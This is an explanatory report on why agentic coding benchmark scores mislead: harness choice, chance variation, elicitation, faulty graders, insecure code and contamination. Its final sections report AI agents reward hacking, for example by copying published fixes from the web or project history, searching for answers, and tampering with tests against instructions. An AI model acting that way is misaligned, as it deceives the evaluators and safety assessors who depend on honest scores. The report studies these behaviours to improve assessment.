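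Many small design choices in a harness affect the score. A harness might make the agent test its work before submitting it, or cut off long error messages, including the line that identifies the fault. The effect of these choices also depends on the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that after the repairs for version 2.1, Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in Claude Code but only 0.9 in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness. Terminus 2 went from 4.9 points ahead of Claude Code to 6.3 points behind. Some of the spread between the nine harnesses may therefore have come from faulty tasks that affected some harnesses more than others.

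A small model can outscore a larger one when the two are run in different harnesses. GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% on version 2.1 in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness and 54.8% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% in Codex CLI, 11 points higher than the larger model in Terminus 2.

Many models do better in their own makers' harnesses, perhaps because the makers train them to use those tools. In *SWE Atlas is Complete*, Siegel (2026) of Scale AI reports results on 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about code, write tests and reorganise programs. Models in their makers' harnesses searched, explored and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much as the same models in a generic harness. They also scored "noticeably higher", though Siegel gives no figure. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is an exception. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, it scored 66.3% in Google's harness and 74.4% in another harness, Terminus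 2.

Broad rankings of agents are more stable than their individual scores. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compared 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the same benchmark. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). The rankings are therefore good evidence for telling a strong agent from a weak one, but much weaker evidence for choosing between two with similar scores.

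Budgets also differ, even when every agent runs at its highest setting. In their 4.0 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 used 8.0 billion tokens and cost about $4,700, while GPT-6 Astra used 1.5 billion and cost about $3,300. A budget can also pay for extra copies of a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on version 2.1, and 91.9% in a mode that divides the work among several agents.

### How much a score moves by chance

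Two runs seldom produce the same score, even with the same setup. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus recorded 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. The score for a given setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run.

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 a model should always choose the most likely token, but the scores still varied, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of more than 1.5 points. Attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. An agent that opens a different file at the start may write a different fix. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of 2 to 3 points may be only noise.

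The choice of tasks is another source of chance. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all those that its makers could have set, and a different sample would give a different score. If an agent attempts each task once, the standard error estimates the combined effect of both sources:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here *p* is the share of tasks that the agent solved and *n* is the number of tasks. In Snorkel AI's table for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 64.8% to 58.2%. As a first approximation, treat each score as if it came from a single attempt per task:

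- For Opus 5.5, √(0.648 × 0.352 / 66) = 0.059, or 5.9 points.
- For GPT-6 Astra, √(0.582 × 0.418 / 66) = 0.061, or 6.1 points.
- For the difference between them, if the two runs are independent, √(5.9² + 6.1²) = 8.5 points.

The lead of 6.6 points is about 0.8 standard errors. If the two agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 40% of the time. To be statistically significant by the usual test, the lead would have to be about 17 points, or 11 tasks.

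Snorkel AI gives much smaller margins, ±3.1 points for Opus 5.5 and ±2.8 for Astra, because they cover only how much a score varies when the same agent repeats the same 66 tasks. By that measure, Opus 5.5 is probably better at these particular tasks. Whether it would also score higher on 66 new tasks of the same kind is much less certain. Safety assessors need to know how agents perform on new tasks because the harm they worry about would occur outside the benchmark.

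### What repeated runs and pairing can repair

The instructions for running Terminal-Bench 4.0 specify five attempts per task. How much the extra attempts reduce a score's standard error depends on how consistent the agent is. If Opus 5.5 solved some tasks every time and the others never, four more attempts at each task would add no information, and the standard error of its score would stay at 5.9 points. If it instead had the same 64.8% chance of solving every task, its 330 attempts would count as 330 independent results, and the standard error would fall to 2.6 points.

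Real agents fall between these extremes. In Siegel's results, models given three attempts at a task were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once as to succeed on all three. A model with a 45% chance of success on every task would be about nine times as likely. Some tasks therefore seem consistently easy for agents and others consistently hard. If so, much of the uncertainty about new tasks would remain even after repeated runs.

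Pairing by task uses the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. If agent A solves 43 of the 66 tasks and agent B solves 38, A leads by 7.6 points. Only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed help show which is better. If A alone solved seven and B alone solved two, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 8.5 to 4.4 points, so the lead is 1.7 standard errors instead of 0.9. That is still not conclusive, because nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as seven to two about 18% of the time. If instead A alone solved fifteen and B alone solved ten, pairing would help little, reducing the standard error only to 7.5 points.

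Neither repetition nor pairing corrects a fault that affects every attempt. If agent B's container has too little memory for a task, all five runs will fail the same way, and pairing will count the task as a win for A. Faulty tests cause the same problem. Neither method corrects for differences in how two testers set up their runs, either. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Snorkel AI's list and 67.2% in Artificial Analysis's own run. That 6.3-point difference is almost as large as Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

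### Elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. How much elicitation a test needs depends on what the testers want to learn.

A company choosing between two models usually wants to test them under equal conditions, so that it does not mistake an advantage in the setup for an advantage in the model. The testing firm Vals AI, for example, runs models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the same harness, Terminus 2. But a shared harness can still favor some models over others. GPT-5.4 scores more than 20 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex CLI, while Terminus 2 helps Gemini 3 Pro. A company that intends to use Codex CLI would learn more from a test in that harness.

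A safety assessor wants to know what a model could do for someone determined to get the most out of it. That person would choose the best harness, pay for more memory and let the agent run for as long as it was making progress. They could also try many times and keep the one attempt that worked, so the assessor may care most about pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A business that needs the agent to work every day would care more about pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both.

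Weak elicitation can hide a capability. If a safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that scored 70% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whether GPT-5.4 needed them would depend on the test setup, even though the model would be equally dangerous either way. It scored 54.8% in Terminus 2 and 77.3% in Codex CLI.

Time and output limits can also lower a model's score. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench with a fixed time limit for each task. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a third-party summary of the company's results, such a limit may hide gains in ability because a model running on a slower server completes fewer steps before time runs out. On version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 often struggled to stay within its output token limit. Its score of 12.4% may be too low because the Terminal-Bench team had not switched on a higher limit that might have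 helped.

Refusals and overlong outputs make up most of the remaining errors on version 4.0. A refusal is a failure for a customer because the work is still undone, but it may also hide an ability that a safety assessor needs to know about. A user could find a wording that the model accepts, or retrain a stolen copy so that it no longer refuses. In some products, a second model takes over when the first refuses. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* tracks these cases separately, which matters because the second model's work is poor evidence about the first.

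For safety assessment, a high score is therefore more conclusive than a low one. An agent that completes a task without cheating is able to do it, but an agent that fails might succeed in a different setup. Assessors can reduce this uncertainty by trying several harnesses and raising the budget until the score stops improving. In Anthropic's experiment, the score was highest with no limit on resources, so a test that stopped at 3x would have understated the model's ability.

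More elicitation does not always make a test more realistic. A developer can tune a harness to a benchmark's public tasks and raise the score without making the agent better at anything else. Some test budgets also exceed what most people who might misuse a model could spend. Thorough testing is expensive for assessors as well. At $4,700 a run, testing Opus 5.5 in nine harnesses would cost about $42,000 and might still miss the best one.

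An assessment can also become outdated without any change in the model, because outsiders keep building better harnesses after the model is released. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can respond by adding safeguards, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

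## What automatic grading misses

An agent with the best harness and an unlimited budget can still fail because the test is wrong. Most agentic coding benchmarks use programs for grading, which makes it cheap and consistent. But a program checks only the behaviour its writer thought of, and it may require details that the agent had no way of knowing.

Automatic grading can reject correct work or accept inadequate work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, call a wrongful rejection a false negative and a wrongful acceptance a false positive.

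### Which way each error moves a safety estimate

False negatives make a model look weaker than it is, so an assessor who relies on the score may conclude that the model needs fewer safeguards than it does. False positives make a model look stronger than it is, so a developer may add safeguards too early, or users may trust code they should have checked. For an assessor of severe risks, false negatives are usually worse, because a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard but cannot undo the harm from a missing one. OpenAI has warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers use to justify releasing a model.

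The balance between the errors shifts as models improve. If each error rate stays the same, an agent's score is

score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

where *c* is the share of tasks on which its work is truly adequate, *r* is the share of adequate work that the tests reject, and *a* is the share of inadequate work that they accept. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *r* is 15% and *a* is 10%. An agent that truly solves 20% of the tasks scores 17% + 8% = 25%, which is too high. An agent that truly solves 90% scores 76.5% + 1% = 77.5%, which is too low. A real improvement of 70 points appears as one of 52.5. Weak agents produce a lot of bad work that lax tests can let through, while strong agents lose more and more of their missing points to tests that are too strict.

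### Correct repairs that fail in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation that the issue did not specify. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not mention. The other seven had various faults.

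The task pylint-dev__pylint-4551 has a test that requires a particular implementation. Pylint is a program that looks for mistakes in Python code, and its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for the diagrams to take account of type hints, which programmers write to record what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. An agent could produce correct diagrams with a differently named function, and the test file would still stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

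In sympy__sympy-18199, the hidden tests cover more than the issue describes. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* that satisfy *x*ⁿ = *a* (mod *p*), meaning that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, 0 is a solution to *x*⁵ = 17 × 17 (mod 17) because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others, and the hidden tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the fault described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

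Both tasks had passed the human review that produced SWE-bench Verified. A mismatch between a task and its tests is apparently easy to overlook until capable agents keep failing in the same place.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If no agent can pass them fairly, the highest fair score is 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. An assessor who took 100% as the maximum could have thought that the best models still could not make about a fifth of the repairs, although most of the missing points were not fairly available.

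The 84% ceiling is only an estimate. Some of the 82 tasks are extremely difficult but not impossible, since an agent might happen to choose the right function name. The audit also left out the other 362 tasks, which agents can evidently pass, but some of their tests may be too lax. GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training. If so, its score without that exposure would have been further below the ceiling than its published score.

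The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gives it as a share of the whole benchmark, which would limit scores to about 41%, roughly half of what models were already scoring. The same article raises the possibility that OpenAI had a strategic motive, because leaked answers can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but it published evidence of the faults in both tasks described here, and anyone can compare the issues with the tests.

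### What a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro can mean

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. The filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and these tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and search the repository for conventions that would settle an apparent ambiguity. A researcher then read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. The other review, in which five experienced engineers examined each task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

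Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have instructions that omit or contradict what the tests require. The Decoder describes an Open Library task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions will fail. Other tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

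The real number of lax tests could be higher. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a lax test produces few failures. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

The leading model's 80.3% amounts to about 587 passes. The smallest possible number of broken tasks among them depends on whose count is right:

| | Agents' review | Overall estimate (30%) | Engineers' review |
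|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 219 | 249 |
| Intact tasks | 531 | 512 | 482 |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 | 75 | 105 |

These minimums assume that the model solved every intact task. If it solved 90% of them, it passed about 126 of the 219 tasks that would be broken under the 30% estimate.

A model can pass a broken task without cheating. If the tests check too little, even an incomplete solution will pass. But the engineers put only about 69 tasks in this group and counted at least 105 broken tasks that the model passed, so weak tests can't explain every pass. A model can also guess correctly. Its training data includes a great deal of human-written code, so it may choose the same function name as the original programmers, or it may match the two spaces used in the surrounding code.

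The model may also have reproduced the solution from its training data or copied it from the project's history. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the project history.

Readers cannot tell from the published score which of these explanations is right. If the 30% estimate is correct, the model's success rate on the intact tasks could be anywhere from 72%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed only 75 of them. A list of the broken tasks would let developers calculate this rate for their own models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI published its finding but not its verdict on each task. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes a separate score for any cleaner subset, and would apply the same rule to companies'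 private benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, but did not disclose what the test contained or who had checked it.

### Faulty repairs that pass

Researchers have also checked passing patches for errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4, in which 12.75% were incorrect but passed. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect. Gorinova and colleagues report that 29.6% of the passing patches in the same study behaved differently from the reference solution, though some of those may be valid alternatives rather than errors.

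*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django. The task django-11276 concerns `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. `urlize()`, which turns web addresses in a text into links, needs a matching change. The developers' test checks only what `escape()` returns, so an agent can receive full credit for repairing `escape()` without updating `urlize()`.

Adding more tests seems the obvious remedy, and *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a two-stage method for doing so. The first stage finds the code that a repair affects and generates tests for any part that the existing tests never run. The second stage creates plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accept, then generates new tests that reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about one in five) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

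Before that, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the tests they had added depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests. Without this check, the method would have counted some correct patches as faulty, and readers could not have detected the error from the final score. The count of 2,184 also depends on the remaining new tests being fair.

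### What maintainers would accept

A project may reject a patch even if it fixes the fault. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often this happens with SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The 296 patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

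METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. Some rejected patches were untidy or did not follow the project's conventions. Others had passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or did not properly fix the fault.

Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the human baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model whose patches they would accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automatic tests.

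The adjustment makes a considerable difference, since the unadjusted gap was 35 points. It assumes that maintainers raise stray objections to human and AI patches at the same rate. The maintainers may have recognised some human patches, which were already part of their projects. If so, the baseline was too high and the adjusted gap too large. They also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that projects normally run.

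METR found weaker evidence that the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that led the field when released, and it did not appear for scikit-learn. This evidence is too weak for a safety assessor to conclude that real ability is growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

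METR does not claim that agents are unable to write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality. It also considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, and objects only to interpreting a 60% score to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues.

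In a side check, METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They considered a rejected patch valid in only one task. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that the tests wrongly reject patches more often than that, but OpenAI looked at the tasks where this was most likely. The standards also differed, since OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject working code, while METR's maintainers could turn down working code because it was badly written.

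Evidence from real projects is consistent with METR's main result. Gorinova and colleagues cite research on 456,000 pull requests by agents across 61,000 repositories, where acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%. These rates are not directly comparable with a benchmark score because the tasks were different and a person may have improved or discarded an agent's work before it reached the project.

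How much the maintainers' objections matter to a safety assessor depends on the harm being assessed. A program for breaking into computers can be useful to a criminal even if it works only once and violates a project's naming rules. For that risk, an acceptance rate would understate what the agent can do. Quality matters more if the concern is that agents will take over long software projects, because they would have to keep building on their own earlier code.

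### Grading by rubric in FrontierCode

Maintainers cannot review every patch that every new model writes. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to record their judgement in advance. For its FrontierCode benchmark, more than 20 open-source maintainers created tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

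Lu and colleagues explain that some of the grading criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any one of them. Such a patch scores zero. Otherwise, a patch's score is the weighted total of all the criteria it satisfies, including lesser ones such as readability.

Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and other checks cover things that SWE-bench does not measure. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code to check that they fail, since a test that passes there has not detected the fault. It can also limit which files the agent changes and how many lines it adds. A language model judges style and design. Another adapts the tests when a correct solution uses unexpected names, so an agent would no longer fail merely for not calling its function `get_annotation`.

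The task authors also tested their own rubrics by writing deliberately incomplete solutions, to see whether any would pass, and valid but unusual ones, to see whether any would fail. This can catch both kinds of grading error, but it depends on how many unusual solutions an author can think of.

One task shows how demanding the criteria can be. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that a program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line. For that reason, the maintainer had made sending every line through the function a blocking criterion, and the patch scored zero. That may well be the right decision for the project, but an assessor would be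 mistaken to conclude from the zero that the model could not write a working solution.

The tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) have 43% more blocking criteria than those in the previous version and need larger changes. The new version also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a fault in one place and the same fault exists in a related place, the agent should find and fix both. SWE-bench's newline task also requires fixing the same fault in two username validators, but its issue text names both.

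| Model, at its best reasoning setting | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on the older version and is 28 points behind on the new one. Models that look similar on easier tasks may therefore differ considerably in how well they handle unstated requirements. But the tasks and the criteria changed together, so the scores cannot show which change widened the gap. Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is also not the share of tasks for which it produced acceptable patches, because a patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points on the others.

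Cognition has a commercial interest in which skills buyers value, and it introduces the new version by citing its experience with Devin. It also keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders cannot check the grading. The company's main claim about accuracy is unclear because Lu and colleagues describe the 81% reduction in one place as a reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as a reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. The design addresses several known faults of automatic tests, but nobody outside the company has measured how well it works.

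### Working code that is not secure

A program can do everything its user asked and still have security flaws. Functional tests check what happens when people use the program as intended, so they seldom detect these flaws. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark to measure the difference between whether code works and whether it is secure. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and accepting the result with little or no review.

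The researchers looked for features in open-source Python projects that a human programmer had first written with a security hole that was later fixed. They removed each feature and had an agent write a request for it that described what it should do without mentioning security. The agent under test then had to write the missing feature. One set of tests checked whether the new code worked, and another checked whether it had the same security hole. People reviewed all the security tests and revised any that depended on one implementation, so that the tests would not reject code that was secure in a different way.

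The current version has 186 tasks. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 106 of them (57.0%), the highest share of any agent tested, but only 22 of those solutions (11.8% of all tasks) were also secure. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of tasks with code that was both working and secure, at 12.9%.

In one task, the agent had to write Django's `verify_password()`, which checks a password against the stored record. Some accounts have no usable password, and Django's secure version still runs a check for these so that the response always takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped this check and immediately returned the correct answer, so it passed the functional tests. But an attacker could measure the response times to work out which usernames exist, then target those accounts.

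More specific security warnings helped only a little. The agents in the main experiment already had a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues told SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, the share of its solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share was 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. In some cases the agent appears to have concentrated on security and neglected the feature.

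SusVibes includes only tasks where a human programmer made a security mistake, so its results do not mean that four-fifths of all working code written by agents is insecure. The original programmers would score zero for security on their first attempts. The results show that agents often make the same security mistakes as people, but not whether they do so more often than a typical programmer would, because the researchers did not have other programmers attempt the tasks.

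Newer agents write working code far more often, but their security has improved less. Endor Labs (2026), which sells security software, tested them on an earlier 200-task version of SusVibes. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor harness produced working code for 84.4% of the tasks and secure code for 7.8%. On Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 in Cursor later achieved the highest security score, 24.0%, and 84.9% of its solutions worked. The company benefits when customers worry about insecure code, but academic work has found similarly low rates. The best agent in *SecureVibeBench* (2026) produced code that was both correct and secure for 23.8% of the 105 C and C++ tasks.

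Insecure code written by an agent is a safety risk because companies that deploy it give attackers more vulnerabilities to exploit. But writing insecure code is poor evidence that a model would be harmless if an attacker used it. An agent may leave a vulnerability in its own code because nobody asked it to check for one, yet find the same vulnerability when asked.

Security tests can also score agents too highly. Compagna (2026), a researcher at Endor Labs, examined several new agents with unexpectedly good security scores, especially Claude Opus 4.8. Some scores were too high because of gaps in the grading, and others because the agents had found or remembered the original developers' fixes. After corrections, the agents' security scores were still far below their scores for working code.

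## Memorised answers and cheating

A fair test can still give a misleading score if the agent passes it without using the skill the test is meant to measure. In Django's newline task, for example, an agent could write the fix from memory because its model was trained on the corrected file. It could also search the web during the test and copy pull request 11099, or leave the bug unfixed and tamper with the tests so that they pass.

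Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader or the setup without doing the intended task. Tampering with tests is one form of it, and most recent studies also count looking up a published fix. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score. According to NIST, the US standards agency, AI developers began to run into reward hacking as they relied more on reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development.

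### Recalling a solution from training

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also probed three models for memorised solutions: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It did the following for each task:

1. OpenAI gave a questioning model, GPT-5, the task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 tried to get the target model to reveal what it knew about the task. GPT-5 could reword its requests and even write the opening words of the target's reply.
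3. After each turn, a judge model noted how much new information about the task the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier replies to plan its next question.
4. Another judge checked each "strong" case to make sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. OpenAI's researchers read through the strong examples that they published.

The most convincing example is the newline patch, which Gemini 3 Flash reproduced, including the file name and line numbers. The task's identifier contains no clue to the fix, so the model must have learned it in training.

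GPT-5.2 received a hint that a Django login function should not query the database when the username is missing. Most programmers would add a check for a missing username. GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, which is in the reference solution but not in the hint. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's change as the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines in a different place, before the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address. Its version could therefore reject valid logins.

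Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, almost word for word. The human fix deleted those lines, so they were in the old code that every agent receives with the task. The quotation shows that the model had seen Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the probe does not show how many points memory adds to a score. One case shows how memory can help an agent pass an unfair test. The tests for django-14725 require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's probe produced fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

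Researchers disagree about whether recalling a solution is cheating. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts it as legitimate because the knowledge is already in the model when the test begins. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, count it as a shortcut if the agent writes code from the remembered solution. The label hardly matters for a capability estimate, because a remembered fix does not show that the agent could repair a fault nobody has repaired before.

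### Looking up the fix during the test

In June 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, published an audit of how often agents look up answers (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, to solve SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The auditor saw the task and everything the model did, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all attempts, the model had found the accepted pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost exactly. In 9%, it had found the fix in the project's stored history.

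Cursor then repeated the test in a sealed harness. It replaced the project history with a single snapshot and blocked all websites except those that supply standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% figure greatly overstates how much look-up inflated the score. It corresponds to about 400 tasks, but Opus 4.8 solved only about 100 fewer tasks when the harness was sealed. If sealing the harness had no other effect, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those 400 tasks without looking up the answer. Discounting every retrieved fix would have given it a score of 32%, less than half the 73.0% it scored with the harness sealed. The sealed score may still be too high, because closing the web does not remove what a model remembers. It is also slightly above the share of tasks that OpenAI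 considers intact.

Sometimes a detail of the test machine prompts an agent to search for an existing solution. In one task, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the data tool jq with the copy already installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began to look for the solution.

Sealing the harness lowered the older Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, and GPT models' scores generally fell less than Opus 4.8's. Jain concludes that newer models hack rewards far more often, but acknowledges that the rate depends on the prompt. For instance, attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark, though the largest drop it reported on SWE-Bench Pro was for its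 own model.

Scale AI saw similar behaviour in newer models. According to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began looking up fixes on the web, in project history and sometimes in the source files of installed packages. Scale changed the benchmark's data in July 2026 to prevent these lookups. The benchmark's repositories come from SWE-Bench Pro, and their restrictive licences do not stop an agent from opening a project's web page.

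Artificial Analysis publishes a reward-hacking rate for each agent it ranks. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines this rate as the share of all attempts that passed the tests but then received a zero for reward hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full record of every passing attempt. On FrontierCode, a rule-based scanner looks for signs such as access to the original pull request, and Claude Opus 5.5 judges the less clear cases. Because the checks differ, the rates are comparable only within one benchmark.

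Installing packages and reading documentation do not count as reward hacking. An agent that searches for the solution, fails to find it and then works out the answer itself is not counted either. The reward hacking rate therefore shows how much cheating would have added to a score, but not how often agents try to cheat.

Attempts to cheat can be very common. Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA tested three openly available models on 300 SWE-bench tasks in nine programming languages. With web access, the agents tried a shortcut in 61% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. Without it, the range was almost the same, at 59% to 91%.

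Gui tested eight models on 20 repairs to Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents had no internet access, and the project history contained nothing later than the fault. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Only two tasks prompted no such search, one of which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. Gui's count may be somewhat high because its most severe category includes listing installed source code and headers, which an engineer repairing a driver might do for good reason.

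Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested as a baseline, showed almost none of this behaviour. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor found that Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes in most of its successful attempts. Cursor's agents could use the web and edit files, while Gui's could only read files and propose a repair. A low rate of cheating in one setup is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

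### Exploiting the grader

An agent that tampers with a test can leave a record much like that of an agent making honest changes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no agent can pass honestly. Its tasks come from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, with the tests changed to contradict the task descriptions.

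The "one-off" version changes a single expected result, so a test might require 3 where the description implies 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result. The SWE-bench set excludes any altered task that either the human fix or an empty patch could pass.

The agents could read and edit the tests. They had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. Any pass meant the agent had broken these instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

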